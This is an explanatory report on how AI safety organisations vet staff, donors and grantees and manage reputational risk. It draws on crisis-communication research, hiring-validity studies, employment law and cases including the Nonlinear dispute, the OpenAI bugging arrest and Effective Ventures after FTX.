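# Vetting staff and managing reputational risk in AI safety organisations

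## What AI safety organisations stand to lose, and how organisations respond to controversy

AI safety organisations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, test those systems, fund such work or advise on rules for AI. Few sell anything. They depend on other people believing what they publish and trusting them with money, confidential access or public authority. A controversy over one employee, donor or grantee can damage that trust even if the organisation's work is sound. Reputational risk is the chance that an organisation loses money, access, staff or influence because people's opinion of it changes. Organisations try to reduce this risk by vetting, which means checking a person or partner before hiring, funding, hosting or promoting them. Governance risk is the chance that a weak board, unclear authority or an unmanaged conflict of interest leads an organisation to act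 wrongly, or to miss that it has. A scandal can expose bad governance, but scandals also happen at well-run organisations.

### The organisations and what they need

Research nonprofits get most of their money from grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows how unequal those grants can be. Epoch, which publishes data on AI progress, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also works with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it measures, and asks before each partnership whether it will keep full editorial independence. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, named the same two funders among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

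Third-party evaluators test AI companies' models or investigate their incidents, so they need the companies' cooperation as well as donors' money. METR, the best known, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies give it model access and free usage. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was previously open to gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers.

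Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, need the confidence of politicians who can close them, and they need to recruit specialists whom companies can pay far more. They also rely on industry support. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK institute's £27 million research fund. Safety teams inside AI companies need authority over colleagues who want to ship a product, and they need outsiders to believe a company's assessment of its own product.

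Funders' advice and grants carry less weight if people suspect an ulterior motive. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that by default it would donate its equity in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy funding free of any financial interest in those companies.

### Why the field is exposed

Money comes from few places. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million and the next-largest funder's at $60 million. Coefficient gave about 72% of the total for all the funders with a 2025 figure. On the bulletin's estimates for 2026 that share falls to around 54%, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and others are scaling up. (These are rough numbers, and some money appears in them twice.)

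Even so, fewer people make the decisions than the list of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder with Cari Tuna, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest. Both men then pledged money to Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making pool.

The professional circles also overlap. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's technical staff and on the advisory board of the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors. FAR.AI, which SFF supports, belongs to a panel that comments on SFF's contested grants, though SFF's operating company says the panel makes no decisions. People also move between institutions that check one another. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety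 Institute. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and some of it is unavoidable in a small specialism. But it means that most possible employers and funders hear a bad story about someone within days, and that critics can link almost any organisation to almost any other.

Some critics have large budgets. Leading the Future, a US political group that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A group like that gains from any episode that makes safety advocates look extreme or self-interested.

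A funder can withdraw support within days. SFF announced its 2026 recommendations on September 30. On October 3 it withdrew one of them, a grant to an individual researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

### Four sources of trouble

Controversies over individuals in this field start in four main ways:

- What a person believes or once said. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996, while he was directing an Oxford research institute.
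- How a person behaved. In 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX; he had been a leading donor to effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of AI safety's money and staff.
- Whom a person is tied to. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, offered a grant to the foundation of a Swedish far-right outlet, and later said it had rejected the grant after further checks.
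- Whether a person keeps confidences. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak; he says he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback, with the sensitive parts removed.

Different kinds of controversy need different kinds of evidence. Misconduct tends to leave witnesses and records. An offensive opinion may be public and undisputed, in which case people argue about how much it matters decades later. A person's ties can be innocent, and people can disagree about whether a disclosure was a leak or whistleblowing.

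### Coombs's theory of crisis response

When a controversy arises, an organisation can defend the person involved, distance itself, apologise, investigate, dismiss someone or change its rules. The communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to predict which responses best protect an organisation's reputation. It builds on the psychological finding that people look for a cause when something bad and unexpected happens. The more they hold the organisation responsible, the angrier they get, the lower they rate it and the less willing they are to support it. Coombs therefore recommends that managers estimate how much blame outsiders assign to the organisation and accept about that much responsibility.

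Coombs sorts crises into three clusters by blame. Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke, in *How Personality Traits Affect Crisis Perceptions*, pair them with responses like this:

| Cluster | Blame | Typical crises | Advised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Weak | False rumour, product tampering, workplace violence | Deny: reject the claim, attack the accuser or point to another culprit |
| Accidental | Low | Technical failure, outsiders' complaints that the organisation behaves wrongly | Diminish: offer an excuse or a justification |
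| Preventable | Strong | Human error, misconduct by management | Rebuild: apologise and compensate |

A crisis moves up a level if the organisation has had a similar one before or has a record of treating people badly. An accident at such an organisation calls for the response to a preventable crisis. Coombs also says that organisations should put the people harmed before their reputation, first telling them what happened, how to protect themselves and what will be done to stop it happening again. He advises against apologising for everything, because a full apology is expensive and an excessive one for a small fault can persuade people that the fault was large.

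The six responses fit this scheme only loosely. A defence can be a denial or, if nobody disputes the facts, a justification. Apology belongs under rebuilding. Investigations, dismissals and new rules are what Coombs calls corrective action. An investigation also postpones the question of blame until someone knows the facts. Distancing works only if outsiders accept that the person is not part of the organisation, which is hard to establish when the public takes any grantee or conference speaker to represent "AI safety".

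It is also unclear how to classify an employee's old opinion. The employer did not cause it but can be blamed for hiring or keeping the person, depending on what it knew. Vetting can therefore increase the blame, because a crisis becomes preventable if the organisation ran a check, found something and did nothing.

### What the experiments found

The idea that blame drives reputation has held up well. The advice on matching responses to clusters has not.

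Claeys and colleagues gave 316 Belgians a story about an invented juice company whose crisis had killed two people. The story had nine versions, which varied the cause of the crisis and the company's response. The company's average reputation score was 5.95 after a victim crisis, 5.48 after an accident and 2.72 after a preventable crisis. Rebuilding produced the highest average score (5.26, against 4.57 for denial and 4.35 for diminishing), but only the difference from diminishing was statistically significant. Matching the response to the type of crisis had no detectable benefit.

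Larger studies have produced similar results. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled 35 investigations and found that reputation had a correlation of −.54 with blame and .23 with the response strategy. Squaring those figures suggests that blame is associated with roughly 29% of the variation in reputation, and the response with roughly 5%. *Measuring a World in Crisis* (Page, 2018) reported an experiment with 1,000 people on a potentially deadly building fire, in which matching the response to the crisis explained half a percent of the variation. Reputation messages overall did have a strong effect in that experiment, so what an organisation says still appears to matter.

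Denial is the riskiest choice. In *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication*, Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) found that when an organisation denied misconduct and then turned out to be responsible, its reputation fell further and people were angrier. In *State of Crisis Communication*, Coombs therefore recommends denial only for false rumours and advises against it whenever responsibility is unclear. He also reviews experiments on "stealing thunder", in which an organisation that reports its own crisis suffers less damage than one whose crisis is revealed by someone else.

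The theory is weakest for moral scandals, such as controversies about racism, fraud or broken promises. In *Scansis as a unique crisis type* (2019), Coombs and Tachkova studied crises that turn into scandals because people see injustice and greed in them. No response they tested improved reputation or reduced anger in the short term. In one of their two studies, fixing the problem while admitting that it was morally wrong produced the least moral outrage. They suspect this response also has a longer-term benefit, but they did not measure it. Their 2023 paper, *Integrating Moral Outrage in Situational Crisis Communication Theory*, added moral outrage to the theory and split its cluster of preventable crises into three.

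All this evidence is weaker when applied to AI safety organisations, because most of the participants were members of the public who read once about a company they had no dealings with. The people who matter to an evaluator are a few grant-makers, officials and company security staff, who may know the person at the centre of the story and will remember it for years.

### Nonprofits and the causes of their scandals

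Nonprofits lost more trust than companies after the same kinds of wrongdoing in three experiments by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, which they summarise in UQ Business School's *Why not-for-profit organisations trigger more negative reactions from consumers than commercial businesses* (2020). The 1,372 participants read about fraud, exploitation of women or unethical labour practices at either a nonprofit or a company. They trusted nonprofits more to begin with, and the loss of trust was especially large when the wrongdoing conflicted with the nonprofit's mission. The researchers found no evidence that a good reputation reduces the loss, which casts doubt on the common advice to build up goodwill as insurance. By the same logic, an evaluator whose mission is impartial measurement should worry more about a hidden conflict of interest than about most other embarrassments.

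According to WU Vienna's *Public-serving organizations hit by crises*, a team led by Jurgen Willems found that people who care about an organisation's mission are hit hardest by a scandal but also appear more willing to forgive during the recovery.

Researchers disagree over how far character and structure cause misconduct. *Examining the Efficacy of Accountability Systems in Preventing Nonprofit Misconduct* (2022) covers 215 US nonprofits with confirmed or alleged misconduct. The most frequent type was financial fraud by individuals against their own organisation, though many other types were common. The study also compared 133 of these nonprofits with 150 that had no known misconduct, and found marked differences in their accountability structures. This suggests that governance matters, but such a comparison cannot show that the structures prevented misconduct.

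After FTX collapsed, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he now put even more weight on oversight, feedback and incentives than on judging whether someone is a bad person. Clare_Diane, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that governance matters but doubts that it can fully protect an organisation from a dangerous individual. She quotes a review of nonprofit scandals which found that every preventive measure researchers had studied, such as audits and internal controls, applied to the organisation as a whole. Staff evaluation and checks on particular jobs had received little study, which is the main reason there is little evidence that vetting individuals prevents scandals.

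### The dispute over protecting a reputation

People who favour reputational caution argue that controversy can stop an organisation from doing its work. An evaluator needs companies to trust it with their models, and a government institute that embarrasses ministers may lose its funding. They also argue that one person's conduct can damage credibility that many colleagues built, so the organisation owes it to those colleagues, and to its donors, to step in. The nonprofit experiments lend this some support. SFF's operating company applies similar reasoning to grants. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably coarsen public debate about AI.

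Critics argue that this kind of caution rewards concealment and conformity. Staff who expect to lose their jobs over an embarrassing disclosure will keep quiet, and managers judged by the absence of scandal have a reason not to look for one. Where a few donors pay for most of the work, an opinion that one of them finds distasteful becomes risky to hold at any organisation. This is a particular worry in a field that began with people taking an unfashionable danger seriously. SFF's 2026 round met some of this opposition. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the fund's operating company, acknowledged a backlash from some of its own evaluators and said that some applications they had recommended did not go through.

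Outside blame roughly matches real wrongdoing in cases of fraud or harassment, so an organisation that cares about its reputation has a reason to behave well. Blame for opinions and associations depends far more on the audience, and a remark that ruins a researcher's reputation with one party's officials may do no harm with the other's.

The "stealing thunder" experiments show that disclosing a problem damages an organisation's reputation less than having somebody else expose it. They don't show that disclosure is always better for reputation than silence, because a concealed problem may never be exposed. An organisation that cares only about its reputation will disclose when the damage from disclosure is smaller than the damage from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure, and will stay silent if it thinks exposure unlikely. Whistleblowers, journalists and boards that ask questions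 all raise the chance of exposure, and an organisation that punishes staff for speaking lowers it.

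## How candidates are screened before they are hired

An organisation can avoid a controversy most easily before it makes a job offer, while it owes the candidate little and can still pick somebody else. AI safety organisations publish a fair amount about how they hire, but nearly all of it concerns whether a person can do the work, rather than whether they will behave decently, keep secrets or embarrass the organisation. Research on hiring has a similar gap. Psychologists have measured how well most methods predict job performance, but serious misconduct is rare, and even a fairly accurate check for a rare event mostly flags innocent people.

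### Applications, test tasks and interviews

METR's *Careers*, Apollo Research's *We’re hiring* and Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* set out similar sequences. (Apollo is an evaluator that tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.)

| Step | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | Code screen | CV and short questions, then a 30-minute call | Application, partly anonymised |
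| Test task | Take-home, paid | Take-home, 2 to 2.5 hours | Take-home, 5 to 10 hours, paid, graded anonymously |
| Interviews | Technical and behavioural | Typically three of an hour each, then an hour with leadership | Coding, technical, then about an hour with the manager |
| Work trial | About two days in person | None listed | None listed |

METR uses only some of these steps for some roles. Epoch AI also varies its steps, and for another opening it filters candidates on anonymised answers before anyone reads a CV. None of the three published lists includes reference checks, a search of public writing or a background check, though the organisations may well do all of these.

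Organisations do their initial screening quickly because they receive so many applications. One received 670 for a single post, and reported reading times range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate. Apollo Research tells applicants in its *Expression of interest* that AI tools help it screen CVs and match candidates, and that its recruiters make the final decision. Applicants also use AI, and recruiters have met candidates whose CVs fitted the job description perfectly but who could not talk about the experience listed on them.

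This makes test tasks more important. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit that recently built an alignment research team, paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals anonymously. The team's research lead thought the proposals and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process. He used interviews mostly to judge fit. He declined to publish the task because another employer might reuse it, and applicants could then prepare for months.

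Anonymous grading stops markers from favouring friends or well-known candidates, which is a danger in a field this small. It also delays every question about who the candidate is, so by the time anyone asks about conduct, the organisation has usually spent many hours on someone it already likes.

### How well the methods predict performance

A selection method's validity is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-analysed the evidence in 2022 and found many of those figures too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues,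 2023) sets the old and new estimates side by side. The last column below gives a pessimistic estimate, which a method's validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
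| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

The error lay in a statistical adjustment. An employer sees the later performance only of the people it hired, and their scores usually cover a narrower range than those of all applicants. The narrower range makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker, so researchers adjust it upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen by other means. This had narrowed the range of their scores only a little, and earlier researchers still applied the large adjustment.

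In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a fixed standard. Squaring the correlations suggests that structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in job performance, against about 4% for unstructured ones. Work samples predict performance slightly less well on average, but slightly better in the pessimistic case. They also produce a larger gap between the average scores of Black and white candidates (.67 of a standard deviation, against .23 for structured interviews), so an employer that relies on them alone may hire a less diverse staff.

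This evidence supports the organisations' decision to build their hiring around realistic tasks. Apollo bases its role-specific interviews on actual engineering, research, governance and operations work, which is also close to what the research supports. An hour-long interview with leadership about motivation and culture is valuable only if the interviewers decide beforehand what to ask and what would count as a good answer.

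The studies behind these figures measured overall performance, not scandals. Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to detect dishonest or irresponsible people. Their average validity is respectable, but in the pessimistic case it is close to zero, and none of the three organisations lists such a test.

### Work trials

A work trial lets colleagues see how someone takes criticism, shares credit and treats junior staff. The final stage of hiring at METR was once a trial that usually lasted a few weeks, but it now typically takes about two days. Most people can be pleasant for that long, so a short trial reveals less about how they treat colleagues. Sackett and colleagues don't separately estimate how well trials predict job performance, and their figure for work samples is the nearest guide.

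Long trials are hard on candidates. Someone with a job, small children or a restrictive visa may be unable to spend three weeks on one. METR pays for tests and trials and covers travel, but says that visa rules can prevent payment. Even without a long trial, the process can take months. One senior applicant to an AI safety organisation went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours and a work trial.

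Some hiring managers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad appointment. This is reasonable when the post gives someone access to secrets or power over vulnerable people. For most other posts it looks excessive, particularly at organisations that believe they have only a few years to do their work.

### References, nominated and informal

Candidates choose referees who like them. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of reference checks at .26 in 1998, and the 2022 re-analysis has no estimate for them. Experience in the field is mixed, but Arcadia's research lead counted references among his two best sources of information. In the discussion of *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, an older account by the Effective Altruism Foundation, one employer also called references very helpful and suggested that competitive fields should spend more time on them, as academia does. The employer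 was unsure how many candidates would dislike being asked for references early.

A back-channel reference comes from someone the candidate did not nominate. *What I’ve learned from informal background checks in EA* argues that references chosen by the candidate reveal little. The author checks on people before working with them or taking their money, and prefers to ask trusted mutual contacts who have worked directly with the person, ideally when something was going badly. The useful questions are what went wrong, how the person handled it and whether the contact would work closely with them again. The author has backed away only twice after such checks, and admits that others might have judged the same evidence differently.

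Conversations with people the candidate did not list as referees can reveal things that an interview will not. Managers who have bullied their staff, for example, seldom list those staff as referees. But the candidate may never hear an accusation made in these conversations, and so cannot answer it. The informant may be a rival or a former partner, and a careless enquiry can expose the candidate's job search to their present employer. In a small field, the same story also tends to reach a hiring manager through several people, who may be mistaken for independent witnesses when they all heard it from the same person.

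An employer can reduce these dangers by asking each informant what they saw themselves, and by putting any serious allegation to the candidate in a form that protects its source. It can also ask the candidate first whether there is anyone it must not contact. Even so, back channels make people cautious. One applicant to AI safety jobs said they had withheld criticism of organisations' hiring because those organisations give references and talk to other employers.

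### Reading what candidates have written

Employers often search for candidates online, but the best-known test of the practice gives little support for using it to predict performance. In *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues asked 86 recruiters to rate the Facebook pages of 416 college students who were applying for full-time jobs, and later obtained performance ratings from some of the students' supervisors. The recruiters' ratings did not predict performance (their correlations with the supervisors' ratings ranged from −.13 to −.04) or who would leave the job, and they tended to favour women and white applicants.

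A researcher's blog is very different from a student's holiday photographs. If a candidate's job will be to write, their published work is a work sample and deserves a careful reading. A search for reputational risk serves a different purpose, which is to find what a hostile journalist could find. A post can matter in that search even if it predicts nothing about the candidate, because the post itself causes the damage. Funders need to check grantees for the same reason, as the Future of Life Institute's offer to the foundation of a Swedish far-right outlet illustrates.

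It is a mistake to confuse screening for reputational risk with screening for how a candidate will behave at work. A tasteless joke from ten years ago may be a publicity problem and still be almost no evidence of how its author will treat colleagues. An employer that rejects a candidate over such a joke should be clear that it is protecting itself from other people's reactions.

### Why most people who fail a check are harmless

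Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 would cause serious harm, and that a check catches 80% of such candidates and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Most employers would be happy with a check that accurate.

Among 10,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous and the check flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495 people. So 575 people fail, and only 80 of them are dangerous:

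80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

The other 86% of flagged candidates have done nothing to deserve rejection. Even so, a flagged candidate is 14 times as likely to be dangerous as the average candidate in the original pool. Those who pass are safer than that pool, since 20 of the 9,425 are dangerous, or about 1 in 470.

Whether a flag justifies a rejection depends on what the employer could lose. The flagged group contains about six harmless people for every dangerous one, so rejecting them all makes sense only if one dangerous hire would do the employer more than about six times as much harm as losing one good candidate. That is probably true for a job with access to a company's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model, but it may not be for a junior research post. An employer with an equally good second candidate loses almost nothing by rejecting the first, but the rejected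 person may lose a career if every employer in the field hears the same rumour.

A better response to a weak signal is to check again. If a second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it flags 64 of the 80 dangerous people and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones, so about 72% of those who fail both checks are dangerous. However, 36 dangerous people get through instead of 20. This improvement depends on the second check being independent. Asking another friend who heard the same story adds almost nothing, whereas a document or a first-hand witness can change the odds considerably.

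A weak signal is an even worse reason to dismiss an existing employee than to reject a candidate. The employer has months or years of direct evidence about how the employee behaves, which should usually outweigh a rumour, and dismissal does far more harm than not making an offer. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the share of candidates for AI safety jobs who would cause serious harm, or the accuracy of the checks employers use on them.

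### The Nonlinear dispute

In 2023 a set of informal warnings about Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, became public. Kat Woods and Drew Spartz of Nonlinear had asked to visit a shared office that Ben Pace managed for people in the field. Pace worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The references Woods listed were positive, but someone else told Pace that former employees felt taken advantage of, over pay among other things, and were too frightened to come forward. Pace allowed the visit because he thought a rule of excluding people over vague, anonymous accusations would be easy to abuse.

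Pace later investigated Nonlinear and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* in September 2023. It relied mainly on the accounts of two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. Both had lived and travelled with Nonlinear's leaders. They alleged poor pay, isolation, pressure to break the law in minor ways, and intimidation to keep them quiet. Pace told readers that he had looked for negative information and was not offering a balanced picture. He paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each.

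Nonlinear rejected the accusations. In December 2023 it published *Nonlinear's Evidence*, with a very long appendix of messages and other documents. It accused the two of making false and misleading claims, and said their compensation had included housing, food and travel as well as cash.

Much of the argument that followed was about Pace's method. Before publication, Nonlinear had asked him for a week to assemble its evidence, and its co-founder, Emerson Spartz, threatened to sue for libel if he refused. Pace published without waiting. In *Effective Aspersions*, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains argued that after months of gathering accusations, Pace should have spent another week reading the answer, as a responsible journalist would. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, defended the decision, arguing that sources who fear retaliation are in most danger before a story appears and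 that publication gives them some protection.

No court or independent investigator has publicly settled the disputed facts. The critics have the stronger case on the method. Searching only for complaints will make almost any manager look worse than a fair search would, which is the reason to hear the other side before publishing. A short extension with a fixed end date would have allowed time for this without leaving the sources exposed for long.

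But private warnings had also served people badly. The nominated references missed the problem, if there was one, and the back-channel warning was too vague for Pace to act on or for Nonlinear to rebut. Publication at least produced specific claims that Nonlinear could answer and others could examine. An impartial investigator with a duty to hear both sides could have done the same with less damage, but nobody in the field had an accepted mandate to investigate.

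### Screening for agreement with the mission

Many AI safety organisations also ask whether a candidate believes in the work. Apollo looks for "an authentic motivation to work on AI safety", including on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It assesses this in the first call and again in the final interview with leadership.

AI safety organisations have good reasons to ask candidates what they think about the risks of AI. Small organisations give staff a lot of freedom and cannot supervise them closely, so it helps if staff would choose the organisation's priorities unprompted. Someone who thinks the risks are imaginary may do the minimum, or treat the job as a way into a company that builds the models. Safety staff inside such companies sometimes have to argue for delaying a profitable product, which is hard to do without conviction.

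The main objection is that interviewers often measure familiarity with the AI safety community rather than conviction. People who hire for these organisations have described questions about which events a candidate attended or which programmes they completed, and candidates get marks for using the right vocabulary. A 23-year-old who has spent a year at the community's social events may pass such a test when a civil servant with 20 years' experience of public emergencies fails. Candidates can also easily fake motivation once they know what the interviewer wants to hear.

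Uniform opinions can also damage the work. If an evaluator's staff all expect catastrophe, they may be slow to notice a flaw in an alarming result, and critics will accuse them of this whether or not it is true. For some protection against this, Apollo's same list of qualities includes staying open to alternative explanations and not clinging to a preferred conclusion.

A sensible compromise is to test for what the job needs. An interviewer can ask a candidate to explain the strongest arguments for and against worrying about AI, then score the reasoning. This rewards understanding without requiring candidates to hold a particular estimate of the danger. Leaders and public communicators are a harder case, because outsiders will reasonably assume they believe what the organisation says.

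### Legal limits in California and the UK

California law restricts the timing and content of background checks. Under its Fair Chance Act, an employer with five or more staff generally may not ask about criminal convictions until it has made a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer over a conviction, it must consider how the offence relates to the job and give the candidate a chance to respond. An employer that buys a report from a background-check company needs the candidate's written permission. State law also stops employers from demanding social media passwords, though they may read public posts.

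California's Labor Code forbids private employers to adopt policies that control employees' political activities or affiliations, and a related section protects applicants from retaliation for such activities. In an advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, METR (2026) promises not to discriminate on nine grounds, which include race and disability but not political views. The Labor Code applies regardless of what an advertisement promises. It is uncertain how far the law reaches when an employer has no general policy about politics but objects to one offensive remark.

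In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants and employees from discrimination over religion or philosophical belief. Supporting a political party does not normally count as a philosophical belief. But an appeal tribunal held in 2009 that a serious conviction about climate change could qualify, and a conviction about the dangers of AI might qualify on similar reasoning. That would complicate screening candidates for their commitment to an organisation's mission, although the Act has exceptions for genuine job requirements. Northern Ireland also bans discrimination over political opinion.

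One British case resembles the problems AI safety nonprofits face. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, declined to employ the researcher Maya Forstater or renew her fellowship after colleagues complained about her statements on sex and gender. A tribunal ruled in 2022 that this was unlawful discrimination and in 2023 awarded her about £100,000. Employers may still respond proportionately when someone expresses a belief in an objectionable way, but the discomfort of colleagues or donors is a poor defence by itself.

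Data protection law also limits what employers can record about candidates. In the UK, political opinions and religious beliefs are special category data, and an employer needs a specific legal justification to record them. The regulator expects employers to tell candidates about vetting and to collect no more than the job requires, so a private spreadsheet of applicants' embarrassing opinions would be hard to justify.

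### Security vetting

Security vetting assesses whether someone might leak, steal or sabotage, or could be bribed or blackmailed into it. A secret debt could therefore matter a lot even if it would never interest a journalist, while an unpopular opinion may be irrelevant. A past affair or addiction gives a blackmailer power mainly while it is hidden, so a candidate who discloses it can become a smaller security risk, although the same disclosure in a reputational check could lead the employer to reject them.

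The UK's AI Security Institute uses the government's vetting system. In its job advertisements, it has required a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions. It has also stated a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check and warned that some roles need higher clearance. Higher levels of clearance include checks on finances and security records, and the most demanding adds a long personal interview. Applicants normally need several years' residence in the UK, which excludes some foreign specialists the institute would like to hire. This vetting is separate from the political screening of officials, which has been an issue in the dispute over the US government's AI testing centre.

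AI companies face a similar threat but lack a government's powers to investigate people. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, considers bribery and extortion of staff alongside computer intrusion. It recommends programmes against insider threats and reducing the number of people who can access the weights. Restricting access helps even when vetting fails, because an employee without access has less to steal or leak.

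Vetting will fail fairly often. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 is a potential spy, fewer than 2% of the people flagged by the check in the earlier example are potential spies. Flagging candidates by nationality would be worse. It would lead employers to reject very large numbers of innocent people, and US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026 shows how little an employer may learn from a CV. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room on September 30. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about September 28. Prosecutors accuse the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined the company in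 July 2025, of planting it. They say security cameras filmed him near the room, which he was not authorised to use.

Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan and repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). They have not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. They argued that he was days from leaving for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a stay during his paternity leave, and that he intended to return. His lawyer said that the arrest had come as a surprise and that Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

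A US judge ordered the former OpenAI engineer held without bail, citing a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of him stealing customer data or source code. His trial is set for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

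If the charge is true, an ordinary check in 2025 would probably have caught nothing. Alfozan's lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. He had also worked in Bay Area technology for about a decade. A deeper investigation might have turned up the royal contact, if it existed by then, but many innocent people have influential acquaintances abroad. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the room, and investigators used the cameras to identify a suspect. Companies that hold valuable secrets need such controls, as well as rules that bind staff after hiring, however carefully they choose people.

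## Effective Ventures after the collapse of FTX

The best-known vetting failure in this field involved a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects through which people enter AI safety, received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation that year. Over about the next three years, the charity and its best-known project also had to answer for their handling of sexual misconduct.

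### An umbrella for a dozen projects

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that gave a legal home to projects with their own leaders and aims. It began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects, according to Zachary Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). It was first called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name now used only by the project that runs the movement's conferences and online forum. Other projects included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has steered many readers towards AI safety, BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Robinson became head of the American charity in January 2023 and later of the Centre for Effective Altruism as well, so he is an interested party, though a fairly frank one.

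The umbrella saved small projects from setting up their own payroll and accounts and registering as charities, but its management did not keep pace with its growth. The projects had a combined budget of over $100 million, yet neither charity had a chief executive. Volunteer board members made the decisions and divided their attention among about a dozen projects. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the British side.

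Bankman-Fried had personal ties to the charity as well as financial ones. He met William MacAskill, one of its founders, in 2013, and MacAskill persuaded him to take a high-paying job and give the money away. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the American charity until 2019. In 2022, Nick Beckstead, a trustee, was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill, another trustee, was an unpaid adviser to its main grant-making programme, the FTX Future Fund. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead therefore ran a fund that gave money to a charity he helped to govern.

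### The collapse and AI safety funding

The Future Fund's five-person team resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

The FTX Future Fund had opened only in February 2022. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, and made an estimated $100 million in grants. TIME puts the total at more than $160 million. Only part of this went to AI, but the loss was large for such a small field.

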